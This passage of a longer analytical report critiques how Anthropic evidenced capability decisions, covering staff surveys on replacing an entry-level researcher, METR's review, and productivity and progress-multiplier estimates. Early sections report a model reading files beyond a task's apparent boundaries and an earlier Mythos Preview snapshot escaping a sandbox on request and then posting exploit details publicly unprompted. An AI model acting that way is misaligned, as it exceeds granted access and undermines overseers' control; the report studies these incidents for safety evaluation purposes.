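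The most important detail Anthropic leaves out is what the partner told the model. Anthropic presents the incident as an example of models using every available tool when they lack "proper instructions about the boundaries of a task," which suggests that nobody had clearly told the model to stay out of those files. The instructions matter because reading a file that seems available is a much smaller problem than reading one after a clear prohibition.

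"One of thousands" is more informative than "a few dozen" because it includes a rough denominator, but one case still leaves the rate very uncertain. If the partner ran 3,000 independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would be about 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 540. The count is also slightly unclear, because the chapter's introduction mentions "isolated cases" involving both snapshots. The partner fixed the weakness before testing Claude Opus 5, so nobody knows whether that model would have used it.

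Anthropic puts this account under "Reports from pilot use" without explaining why, although the incident happened during an evaluation. One likely reason is that someone with early access reported the finding to Anthropic, and the evaluation was not designed to measure it. The section also already covered more than everyday work, since the internal traffic described just before the incident includes evaluation transcripts. The placement is harmless if readers notice it, but those who rely on the heading could easily think that a customer's ordinary coding session had gone wrong.

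Anthropic says it reports incidents that "shed light on the model's behavior" and has "erred on the side of reporting." It left out two related observations from partners because it needed third-party approval to describe them.

### How the sandbox story changed in the press

According to a footnote in the Mythos Preview account, the researcher learned of the escape from an unexpected email "while eating a sandwich in a park." This detail is the part people remember, though it is irrelevant to the model's behavior. The neighboring footnote has attracted less attention but is much more important. The sandbox was separate from the computers that ran the model, and the incident did not show the model fully escaping Anthropic's control.

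The day after the card appeared, Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026) listed the incident under the label "Hack + brag." The short entry is accurate about the bypass and the public posts. It leaves out that the model was an earlier version and had instructions to escape, so a reader would naturally assume the model did all of this unprompted.

The Next Web's *Anthropic’s most capable AI escaped its sandbox and emailed a researcher* (2026) goes further. It says that the model had no instruction to make the public posts, but never mentions the instruction to escape. The original account includes both facts, so readers can tell that only the public posts were unrequested. Leaving out the instruction to escape makes all of the model's actions seem unrequested. The full headline also presents the escape as the reason Anthropic would not release the model,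 but Anthropic attributes that decision largely to the model's hacking abilities in general.

Other writers kept the qualifications but put the vivid part first. Landymore's *Anthropic Warns That "Reckless" Claude Mythos Escaped a Sandbox Environment During Testing* explains that a simulated user requested the escape and that the incidents involved an earlier version, but only well below a headline about the escape and a subheading about the sandwich. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* also opens with the sandwich and the email, but mentions in the next paragraph that researchers had asked the model to try to break out. Anyone who reads only the beginning of either article gets roughly the same story as a reader of The Next Web.

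The most careful retelling came almost four months later in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613* (2026), an entry in a public catalog of harms and near misses involving AI. The entry covers only the unrequested posting of exploit details. Its editor explicitly excludes the escape and the email because the model was instructed to do both. The entry dates the incident to April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic published the card. The test must have happened earlier, but Anthropic did not give a date for it.

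## Staff surveys on whether a model could replace a researcher

Until early 2026, a model crossed Anthropic's AI R&D-4 capability threshold if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic." A single incident cannot show whether a model could do an entire job. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it decided, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that the model had not crossed the threshold.

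Anthropic reported that none of the 16 staff surveyed thought the model qualified. Five had first answered that it already did, or probably would within three months. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, later examined the survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, although METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low.

### Why a survey carried the decision

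Anthropic had automated tests for this threshold, and a low enough score would have shown that a model had not reached it. In one suite, the model worked on scaled-down versions of past research projects by Anthropic staff. A score below 0.6 meant the model was not at the level of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported a score of 0.355 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and 0.612 for Opus 4.6 nine months later.

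Other tests gave similar results. Opus 4.6 made a piece of low-level code run 427 times faster with an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and organizes its work) and, at best, 190 times faster with the standard one. Anthropic considered a 300-fold speedup equal to about 40 hours of expert work. The model failed a few tests. For example, the compiler it wrote for an unfamiliar programming language passed about 66% of the complex checks, short of the required 90%. But Anthropic judged most of the tests saturated, meaning that they could no longer show that a model was below the threshold.

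Anthropic had started to study how staff used Opus 4.6 in its coding tool. It found a "significant number" of real tasks that the model failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward, though it did not say how many. Anthropic wrote that its decision rested "primarily" on the staff survey, and that the case for ruling out the threshold was more tenuous than for any previous model.

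A different survey result would have changed the official finding but probably not the safeguards. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed a level of security that the model already had and a written case that the company had reduced the risks from a model with misaligned goals. Anthropic prepared a report on those risks anyway. It had promised to do so for any frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments" of ability.

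Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, relies mainly on the same 16 answers to support its claim that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models pose a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research in any field, from energy to cyberwarfare. The survey may be too weak to support a claim that broad, even if it is good enough to inform a close decision about one threshold.

### From five answers to none

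Anthropic asked staff whether, in their own area of work, the model could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher, known internally as an L4, after three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools. A "yes" meant a probability above 50%. Eleven said replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already replace an L4.

According to Anthropic, several of the last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as that the model was unlikely to handle a week-long task even with human help, or that it barely sped up their own work. Anthropic contacted all five and reports that each had either been thinking of "an easier or different threshold" or became more pessimistic on reflection.

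Someone who thinks a model could replace a colleague, but that it could not finish a week's work with help, has probably misread one of the questions, so it was sensible for Anthropic to check. But Anthropic did not also check with the other eleven respondents, and following up only on "yes" answers can lower the "yes" count but never raise it.

Suppose that 4 of 16 employees believe the model meets the threshold, but three employees misread the question, so one of the four answers "unlikely" and two of the other twelve answer "likely." The first count is then five "likely" and eleven "unlikely," the same as in the real survey. If the company speaks only to the five, it corrects two mistakes and reports that three employees believe the model meets the threshold. If it speaks to everyone, it also finds the third mistake and reports the correct figure of four. These numbers are invented, but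 whatever the numbers are, any error from speaking only to those who answered "likely" makes the count too low.

Some of the eleven may also have given surprising combinations of answers. One respondent estimated that using the model increased their productivity by 700%. If that person also answered "unlikely," Anthropic had as much reason to ask them what they meant as to ask a respondent who expected a replacement but reported little benefit.

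The follow-up may also cast doubt on the other answers. If all five "yes" answers were mistaken or hasty, nearly a third of respondents misunderstood Anthropic's question or had not thought it through. The other eleven answered the same question, and their agreement with the company's conclusion doesn't show that they answered more carefully.

In the card's survey section, Anthropic published the original split and explained the follow-up, but it left this detail out of the summaries. The overview of the autonomy tests gives the result as "0 of 16." In the conclusions near the front of the card, Anthropic reports that none of the participants believed the model could automate the role with "current or near-future" scaffolding, but a few sentences later it says "some survey respondents" felt that the model already could, given sufficiently powerful scaffolding. Both statements can be true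 if sufficiently powerful scaffolding is more than three months away, but Anthropic does not explain this.

The Risk Report gives only the final result: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." Only the system card says that five people had first answered differently. The Risk Report does add that the answers were based partly on use of earlier snapshots, so some respondents may have been judging a version slightly different from the one Anthropic released.

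### METR's objections to the survey

METR began its official review on March 6, 2026, and received the survey questions and a summary of the follow-up conversations from Anthropic. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) grades each objection by its effect on the argument. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the main conclusion, a significant one creates real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the conclusion, and a critical one would probably overturn it. METR found no critical issues.

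The most damaging objection is that the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)," covered too wide a range. An employee who saw no chance and one who put the chance at 45% would have chosen the same answer. If all 16 had estimated 40%, the published result would still have been none of 16, yet a 40% chance of crossing the threshold within three months is far from very low. METR rates this issue as significant, and it is hard to see how any analysis of the answers could fix it, because the survey did not record how far below 50% each estimate was.

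METR also doubts that respondents can judge these matters accurately, and it considers this concern significant too. Its randomized trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity left it skeptical of what people say in surveys about AI's effect on their work. It is especially skeptical when people estimate what a model they have hardly used could do with better tools. In the speedup test, for example, the experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's best result, which an employee who knew only the standard tools might not have expected.

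Anthropic's previous surveys had focused on power users, the staff who used Claude most. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic also included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles, because power users may do work that is unusually easy to automate. The change probably made the group more typical of the company, but probably also brought in people with less experience of the model, whom METR trusts least to forecast its limits. Anthropic acknowledges this tradeoff and says it would like to survey a wider range of staff.

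One of METR's three minor objections is to the survey's framing. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL-4 is the stricter safety level linked to the threshold), and its opening sentence described it as "one of our main inputs" on ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table whose label referred to capabilities of an L4 "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thinks all of this could nudge employees toward answers that make the model look less capable. METR does not consider it inappropriate to mention the survey's purpose, and the opening sentence allows for either result. The label is worse because respondents see what the company expects before they answer.

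METR rated the selective follow-up as another minor issue. Employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct conversation than on a form. METR found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone strongly, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. The rating is reasonable for the overall risk conclusion, which would still hold with a few "likely" answers. But the statement that "none" of the participants believed the threshold was met depends on the follow-up, because the number was five before those conversations.

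The last minor issue is the sample of 16, which METR says makes the survey a weaker source of information.

METR has two further objections to Anthropic's conclusions from the survey, and rates both as significant. First, Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, assuming that a model unable to automate AI research could not automate fields such as weapons research either. METR thinks this is probably correct but wants an explicit argument for it. Second, METR points out that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing a researcher. Models might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyze the results while people only chose the direction. Every respondent could then truthfully answer that the model was not a drop-in replacement, and progress could still become dangerously fast.

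### The missing answer and the expected correction

One of the five respondents never said that the model fell short, but Anthropic counted this person's first answer as a "no." In correspondence with METR, Anthropic wrote that the person "was clearly answering something different." That may well be true, but it only shows that the answer did not count as a "yes."

METR called this a significant issue in how Anthropic presented its evidence. It suggested that it would be more accurate to say that one participant did not directly answer the question and the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%. Even one missing answer matters for a claim of unanimity, because a single exception would make the claim false. The participant who did not directly answer was also one of the five most likely to be an exception.

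METR also found a smaller problem in the wording. The survey asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, but Anthropic's Risk Report left out "modest", which makes the result sound stronger than it was. A respondent might think that modest improvements would not be enough but that an ambitious three-month project would be, and the published wording implies that this person had ruled out both. The Opus 4.6 card also omits "modest" when it describes the question.

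METR (2026) published two versions of its review on May 8, 2026. The original covers the Risk Report as it stood on April 27. METR removed two objections from the updated version because it assumed Anthropic would make clear that one respondent never directly answered and would add the word "modest." The updated version therefore contains no complaints about how the evidence is presented, although Anthropic's changes had not yet appeared. METR recommends reading the original.

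In the same post, METR said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along these lines, and promised a further review if the revision included anything that materially affected its opinions. It is unclear whether Anthropic has published the correction. The February text of the Risk Report contains the original sentence. The expected change applied only to that report, but the system card makes the same claim about all 16 respondents. The card's change log, which runs to March 6, 2026, has no entry on the survey.

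### Why METR still agreed that the risk was very low

METR wrote that it would likely disagree with the conclusion if it had to rely only on the evidence in the original Risk Report. It agreed because its own tests of Opus 4.6 on software tasks indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields. Also, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that the model had substantially automated any field of science that could pose a serious risk.

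Anthropic privately gave METR more material, including examples of mistakes the model made and an analysis of how staff used it. METR considered this meaningful evidence of lower risk, but not enough without the outside evidence.

Much of the evidence that persuaded METR was the absence of such reports during months of public use, which came after Anthropic made its decision. METR's agreement therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion but not its method. A company that used the same survey for a more capable model could be just as confident in a false conclusion, and public use would expose the mistake only after release.

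Anthropic's next survey, in April 2026, provides another rough check. Staff answered similar questions about Claude Mythos Preview, a considerably stronger model, and only one of 18 thought it was already a replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer. It would be strange if many staff thought the weaker Opus 4.6 had become one since February. The February answer of "unlikely" was therefore probably right, even though the survey was a poor way to establish it.

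### Earlier and later surveys

Anthropic has changed the survey each time, so the results cannot be read as a trend. The table compares the surveys for Opus 4, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

| | Opus 4, May 2025 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 4 researchers | 16 technical staff in varied roles | 18 participants, roles not given |
| Preparation | Over two hours of deliberate testing | Not described | Not described |
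| What Anthropic asked | Whether the model could completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher | Whether it could replace an L4 after three months of improvements | Whether it already could, or might after three months of scaffolding work |
| First answers | No one said yes | 2 already, 3 likely, 11 unlikely | 1 already, 4 gave a 50% chance |
| Follow-up | None described | Only with the five | None |
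| Pass mark set in advance | Yes | No | None stated |
| Part in the decision | One of several tests | Main evidence | Supporting evidence |

The Opus 4 survey had the fewest participants but in some ways the best design. Participants tried the model on their own research tasks, took notes and kept transcripts before answering. Anthropic also decided in advance that it would rule out the threshold if fewer than half of participants believed the model could automate a junior researcher and the median productivity boost was below threefold. Anthropic did not have to rely on the survey for its decision, because the model was still far below the pass mark on the research suite.

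For Opus 4.6, Anthropic set no such limit. It wrote only that a model at the threshold should receive "many affirmative responses" across most or all parts of the company. Opus 4.6 would have passed under the old rule on its first answers, without any follow-up, because five of 16 (31%) is under half and the median productivity estimate was a doubling, which is under threefold. The old rule does not fit exactly, since the new question allowed three months of improvements and was arguably easier to answer "yes" to. Still, Anthropic could have reported that a minority of staff thought the model was at or near the threshold, and defended its decision on that basis.

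When Anthropic surveyed staff about Mythos Preview, it published their first answers without following up with respondents. It added that the numbers would probably fall after "a clarifying dialogue," as they had for Opus 4.6. This is more transparent because readers can see the raw result and judge the prediction. But the prediction assumes that respondents erred only by overrating the model. Following up with everyone could also have revealed people who had answered too cautiously.

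Anthropic reached zero for Opus 4.6 only after the follow-up, so that figure isn't comparable with the one "already" for Mythos Preview. Before any follow-up, 5 of 16 people thought Opus 4.6 was at the level of an L4 or likely to reach it within three months. For Mythos Preview, 5 of 18 thought it was already there or had an even chance of getting there. (This assumes that the four who gave even odds did not include the one who said "already.") The share fell slightly, from 31% to 28%, although Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as a striking leap in ability.

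The two groups may have understood the question differently, or staff may expect more of an L4 as models improve. With so few people, the difference could also be chance. A survey that gives nearly the same result for two such different models is a poor way to detect when a model crosses a threshold.

The written comments are more informative than the yes-or-no votes because they are more specific. Staff said that Opus 4.6 had enough "raw power" and sometimes finished an L4's week of work in under a day with some guidance. But it lacked taste, could not manage a week-long task on its own when the goal was ambiguous, and did not understand the organization's priorities. These three complaints appear again in Anthropic's list for Mythos Preview, and at least the one about week-long tasks could be tested. None of the staff thought the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than the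 one from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5. People who have used both models are better placed to make that comparison than to forecast what new tools will do.

The survey also became less central to Anthropic's assessment. By the time of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic had replaced the old threshold with a higher one, which a model would cross if it could substitute for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Asking whether a model could replace a junior researcher is still useful for the first criterion, because a model that can't do that can't replace the whole staff. It is much less useful for the second because, as METR objected, AI could speed up research without replacing anyone. Anthropic nevertheless described the survey as consistent with Mythos Preview not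 producing two years of progress in one, but gave everyday use of the model as its main reason for deciding that the threshold had not been crossed.

Readers of the Fable 5.1 card, which has no survey section, have no comparable count.

### What 16 answers can support

A small survey is consistent with a wide range of views among the whole staff. If 17% of Anthropic's technical staff believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, the chance that 16 of them picked at random would all say "no" is 0.83^16, or about 5%. A higher share would make this published result less likely, so 17% is the usual upper limit at 95% confidence.

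The table applies the same reasoning to the other results. It gives only an upper limit for a survey with no "yes" answers. The other ranges have both a lower and an upper limit, so they are calculated slightly differently.

| Result | Share who said yes | True share it allows, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4: 0 of 4 | 0% | Up to 53% |
| Opus 4.6, first answers: 5 of 16 | 31% | 11% to 59% |
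| Opus 4.6, as published: 0 of 16 | 0% | Up to 17% |
| Opus 4.6, without the missing answer: 0 of 15 | 0% | Up to 18% |
| Mythos Preview, already a replacement: 1 of 18 | 6% | 0.1% to 27% |
| Mythos Preview, including even odds: 5 of 18 | 28% | 10% to 53% |

Anthropic had set its threshold for Opus 4 (first row) at half of participants, but even a unanimous "no" from four people could not show, at this level of confidence, that fewer than half of researchers would say "yes." Leaving out the missing answer for Opus 4.6 barely changes the upper limit. Counting it as a "yes" makes the result 1 of 16 and raises the upper limit to about 30%.

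These ranges assume random sampling, which Anthropic has not shown it used. For Opus 4.6, it chose people partly for their roles, which can make a group more varied but does not make it random. It did not say how many people it invited. If 60 people received the survey and 16 replied, those 16 may have been the ones with strong opinions or spare time. The calculation also treats each answer as independent, but colleagues who read the same internal discussions may share the same mistakes. The real uncertainty is therefore wider than the table shows, by an unknown amount.

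The percentages estimate the share of staff who hold an opinion, not the probability that the opinion is true. If 17% of staff think a model meets the threshold, the chance that it does could be close to zero or close to one, depending on what those people know. Similarly, if sixteen forecasters all correctly put the chance of rain at 40%, the share who think rain is likely would be 0%, but the chance of rain would still be 40%.

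A lone "yes" may be correct. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked staff about their own areas, and some jobs are easier to automate than others. A model could replace one person's junior colleague who spends all day on well-defined programming tasks, but be unable to replace anyone in the other fifteen respondents' areas. Their "no" answers would not contradict the "yes". This is a good reason for Anthropic to expect agreement across many areas before declaring that a model has crossed the threshold. It is also a reason to publish which areas the "yes" answers came from.

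### A better question

Most of these problems are easy to fix. Here is an invented question that Anthropic could have asked about Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

> Suppose that on May 1 your team could either hire an entry-level researcher or use Opus 4.6 with the tools you expect to have by then. What is the probability, from 0% to 100%, that the model would do all of that person's work for a month at least as well, with no more supervision than they would need? Which versions of the model have you used, and for how many hours?

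Readers could then tell an answer of 2% from an answer of 45%. The question describes a job and a period, so respondents are less likely to imagine different thresholds, and it does not reveal what the company hopes to hear. Anthropic could publish every answer next to the person's hours of use, without names, so that readers could see whether experienced users were more or less worried. Anyone following up could contact all respondents, ideally without knowing their first answers. In May, staff could also give the model some of that work and see whose forecasts were accurate, which would begin to address METR's doubts about calibration.

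METR's recommendations are similar. It suggests adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)," or letting respondents enter any percentage. It also recommends neutral wording, a larger sample, and a better description of what access respondents had to the model and for how long.

Adding finer answer choices should take priority over surveying more people. If 160 randomly chosen employees all said "no," the upper limit on the share of staff who think a model could replace a researcher would fall from 17% to about 2%. But if the lowest choice still covered everything below 50%, all 160 could think the chance was 40% and the company wouldn't know. Even a perfect question would reveal faster progress too late if staff were slow to notice it. METR recommends tracking measures that could give earlier warning, such as algorithmic efficiency over time and spending on the various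 inputs to AI research.

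## Self-reported productivity and the estimate of faster research

For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive the model made them, compared with having no AI help. The average answer was about 4×. Anthropic then estimated that the progress multiplier, meaning how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than without it, was below 2×. A multiplier of 2× would have crossed the capability threshold, but Anthropic did not publish how it got from 4× to below 2×.

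### Why Anthropic needed the estimate

Anthropic combines scores from hundreds of benchmarks into an index of each model's capability and compares the index's recent slope with its earlier slope. With Mythos Preview included, the recent slope was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where Anthropic divided the two periods. Most of that range is above 2×, so the company had to explain why it did not think AI had caused the change.

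Anthropic gave four reasons. First, it interviewed the people responsible for the gains it could identify and found that they had made those advances without much help from AI. Second, the steeper slope reflected work done with earlier models, because Mythos Preview had not yet helped to build a successor. The productivity survey was part of the third reason. Fourth, several early claims that the model had made major research contributions proved to be overstated when Anthropic checked them. In some apparent discoveries, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that it checked only the positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that staff underrated.

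The survey can't explain the steeper slope, because staff were rating a model that had contributed little or nothing to it. The survey is useful for predicting how much Mythos Preview will speed up work on later models.

### What an average of 4× leaves open

Anthropic reported a geometric mean, which for five answers is the fifth root of their product. If five employees answer 1×, 2×, 4×, 8× and 16×, the product is 1,024 and the geometric mean is 4×, while the ordinary mean is 6.2×. The geometric mean keeps a few very large answers from dominating the result. It also suits guesses that are off by a factor, such as half or double the true value, rather than by a fixed amount.

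Five answers of 4× would give the same geometric mean. Anthropic describes the distribution as "wide" but gives no range, so readers cannot tell whether most staff answered near 4× or whether some saw no benefit and others reported 20×. The spread of answers affects the company's total output. If the five invented answers above are accurate and the employees are otherwise equally productive, together they do the work of 31 people without AI, and one of them does more than half of it.

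The passage also omits the number of respondents, the wording of the question, the response rate and how long people had used the model. In a footnote to its own survey, METR (2026) describes the Mythos Preview survey as a 130-person Slack poll. Readers of the card would not know that this group was much larger than the 18 people who answered the question about replacing a researcher.

The baseline is also hard to judge, because many of these employees had probably not worked without AI in a long time and had to imagine doing so. Their answers also include the benefits of every earlier model. In Anthropic's February survey on Claude Opus 4.6, the median estimate was already 2×. If the two surveys were comparable, which is doubtful, Mythos Preview would have roughly doubled productivity rather than quadrupled it.

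### From productivity to progress

Anthropic gives two reasons why research would not advance four times as fast. Researchers must test promising ideas at large scale, and working faster does not give them the extra computing power this takes. Research also has diminishing returns, so each additional hour of work tends to add less than the one before.

To allow for this, Anthropic used its "best estimates" of the elasticity of progress with respect to researcher output, which is the percentage by which progress speeds up when researcher output rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 0.2, for example, 1% more output makes progress about 0.2% faster.

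Anthropic does not publish its elasticity, but it does provide a clue. Doubling the pace of progress through staff productivity would, it estimates, take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe," or about 40×. The following reconstruction starts from that remark. It is not Anthropic's own calculation, and it assumes that the elasticity, e, stays the same at every level of productivity:

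progress multiplier = (productivity uplift)^e

If an uplift of 40× gives a multiplier of 2×, then e = ln 2 / ln 40, or about 0.19. An uplift of 4× then gives 4^0.19, or about 1.3×, so staff who are four times as productive would make research advance about 30% faster. The result does not depend much on the exact meaning of "roughly an order of magnitude." If Anthropic meant anything from 5 to 20 times the observed uplift, the multiplier is between 1.25× and 1.4×.

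The elasticity matters far more, as the table shows.

| Elasticity (e) | Multiplier if uplift is 4× | Multiplier if uplift is 2× | Uplift needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.15× | 1.07× | About 1,000× |
| 0.19 (reconstructed) | 1.3× | 1.14× | About 40× |
| 0.3 | 1.5× | 1.2× | 10× |
| 0.5 | 2× | 1.4× | 4× |
| 0.7 | 2.6× | 1.6× | 2.7× |
| 1 | 4× | 2× | 2× |

At a 4× productivity gain, Anthropic's conclusion holds for any elasticity below 0.5. Even if staff had underestimated their productivity by half, an elasticity of 0.19 would give a multiplier of only about 1.5×. The argument therefore depends mostly on the elasticity, which outsiders cannot check, rather than on the survey result.

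A constant elasticity may also be the wrong model. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese article on self-improving AI, applies Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a process nobody can speed up limits the speed of the whole. If staff work takes 51% of the time needed to develop a model and waiting for computers takes the other 49%, a 40× uplift on staff work would double the overall pace, as in Anthropic's remark. But a 4× uplift would already give a multiplier of 1.6×, because it would remove three-quarters of the staff time. That is still below 2×, but closer to it than in the first reconstruction.

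Neither version includes research that AI might carry out by itself. Anthropic limits its estimate to "this channel," meaning the productivity of its staff.

### Why the 4× may be too high

Five months later, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card included a statement from METR, which suspected that the survey's original self-reports "may have been overestimated." METR expected the newer model to help researchers more than Mythos Preview had, but it did not estimate by how much, and it considered Anthropic's methods outside the scope of its assessment.

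If METR is right that the survey overstates productivity uplift, Anthropic's conclusion that progress had not doubled is better supported. With the reconstructed elasticity, a true uplift of 2× would multiply the rate of progress by only 1.14.

METR's survey suggests how staff could have given too high an estimate. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more useful it had made their work, by their own or their team's standards (value). The median answer was 3× for speed but between 1.4× and 2× for value, depending on how METR phrased the question.

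The two can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the working week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI doesn't speed up the other nine-tenths, the week's work would have taken 3.9 times as long without it (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30). That person could honestly report a speedup of almost 4× even if the only extra output was a website nobody needed. METR guesses that Anthropic's respondents answered in roughly this way, by thinking about the tasks they now do with AI rather than the ones they would have done without it.

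METR's survey has weaknesses of its own. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and METR's staff, who know its earlier findings, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven people who had reported gains of 10× or more on at least two measures of value. It could find public work by only two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. Most respondents probably used weaker models than Mythos Preview, so their lower answers are not direct evidence against Anthropic's figure.

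METR recommends that AI companies ask about value, which is closer to what the companies want to know. It also recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about the staff they oversee, since they may give less biased answers than people judging their own work.

### What METR found when it timed the work

From February to June 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed their tasks in advance, METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one, and the developers recorded how long each task took. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Yet the developers overestimated how much time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points, which means they believed it had cut their time by roughly a fifth.

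The slowdown finding is out of date, because the tools of early 2025 were much weaker than Mythos Preview. But the trial shows that experienced people can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower.

METR tried to update the result with a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time, AI appeared to reduce task time by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for the newcomers, although both confidence intervals included slowdowns of up to 9%.

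METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to record the time spent. METR thinks the real speedup was probably larger than it measured.

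The trial and the speed survey therefore err in opposite directions. The trial never includes a task that takes two hours with AI but would have taken 20 without it, while the survey counts that task as a tenfold gain even if it was barely worth doing. The true benefit probably lies in the wide range between the two estimates.

### A fuller study from Anthropic

Anthropic had already described a staff survey properly in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). It surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them and used a privacy-preserving tool to analyze 200,000 transcripts from its coding tool. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work and estimated that it made them 50% more productive. They recalled using it in 28% of their work a year earlier, with a 20% productivity gain.

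According to the appendix, posts in several Slack channels produced 68 responses. Anthropic also wrote directly to 207 people in 20 varied teams, and 64 (31%) replied. Anthropic warns that people with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to respond. Because the survey was not anonymous, employees may also have exaggerated how much their employer's product helped them. Anthropic published the survey questions, so readers can see what "productivity" meant to the people estimating it.

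The study is detailed enough to test METR's concern about low-value tasks. Respondents said that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without Claude. If Claude was involved in 59% of their work, about 16% of all their work was new work of this kind (0.27 × 0.59). One of Anthropic's examples is an interactive data dashboard, which METR also uses as an example of work that AI makes quick but that may not matter much. Some of the new work was surely valuable, including extra tests and exploratory research. But in a survey about speed, the dashboard would count as much as an important experiment that took equally long to do by hand.

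The study also measured output directly rather than relying on impressions. When Anthropic's engineers adopted the coding tool, they merged 67% more code changes per person per day into shared projects. Anthropic considers this rough support for the 50% estimate. The evidence is useful, but the comparison has no control group, and engineers may have started to merge smaller changes. More than half of respondents also said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work, so a lot of the added output still needed their attention.

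Readers of the 2025 study can see the likely errors in its 50% figure and guess their direction. They can't do this for the later 4× figure, though that doesn't make the 50% more accurate.

### Human involvement in Google DeepMind's code

In October 2026, Google DeepMind studied the same question by instead counting how often people still had to step in. The main findings on AI research in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) were that the whole process had not accelerated significantly and that people remained involved even as AI took over some parts of it.

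Huxiu reported that by September AI was completing 91.3% of the code changes at Google DeepMind, but that only 11.9% of merge requests (proposals to add finished code to a shared project) were fully autonomous. In the rest, people still set the direction, made repeated corrections or rewrote important parts.

The 88.1% figure measures supervision and is compatible with almost any level of productivity. It covers both an engineer who gives three short instructions and gets back a day's work in ten minutes and one who rewrites most of the code by hand. The boundary is also somewhat arbitrary. Google DeepMind counts a request as fully autonomous if it took fewer than three human turns, so a person may have corrected the model once or twice in such a request. Each request also counts equally, whether it fixes a typo or develops a new training method.

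OpenAI publishes a wider range of measures. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) covers staff use of AI agents, researchers' opinions of them, the number of lines of code changed and the number of experiments people run. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. These completion rates measure what AI can do alone, but most of Anthropic's 4× presumably came from people and AI working together.

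Google DeepMind's finding of no significant acceleration seems to conflict with what its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said the following month. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) describes an interview in which he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The lab's view may have changed, but both statements could also be true, because a trend compares today's pace with the past, while a progress multiplier compares it with what today's pace would be without AI. For example, if research had become harder and progress without AI would have slowed to 80% of last year's pace, a multiplier of 1.3× would raise it to 104%. The trend would look almost flat, even though nearly a quarter of current progress depended on AI.

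In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic similarly calls internal use of AI "a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress" but sees no clear sign of dramatic acceleration beyond that rate. Instead of a productivity survey, it now relies on its capability index and on internal measures, many of which it redacts. METR saw more of this evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The new measures depend less on what employees believe about themselves, but Anthropic warns that they lag and could miss a very recent acceleration. A survey takes only a few days, so Anthropic could have kept it as an early warning, preferably with a question about value.

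## Everyday use as the main ground for a capability decision

Anthropic's main reason for finding that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research was its staff's experience with the model. They had used it extensively in their daily work, had looked for parts of that work it could take over, and did not think it was close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. The staff survey and the productivity estimate were only supporting evidence.

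Anthropic gave the same main reason in its cards for Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in September. A model can cross the threshold either by replacing the research staff at a competitive cost (within a factor of five, according to the later cards) or by dramatically accelerating AI progress, and this reason addresses only the first.

### One official's judgement

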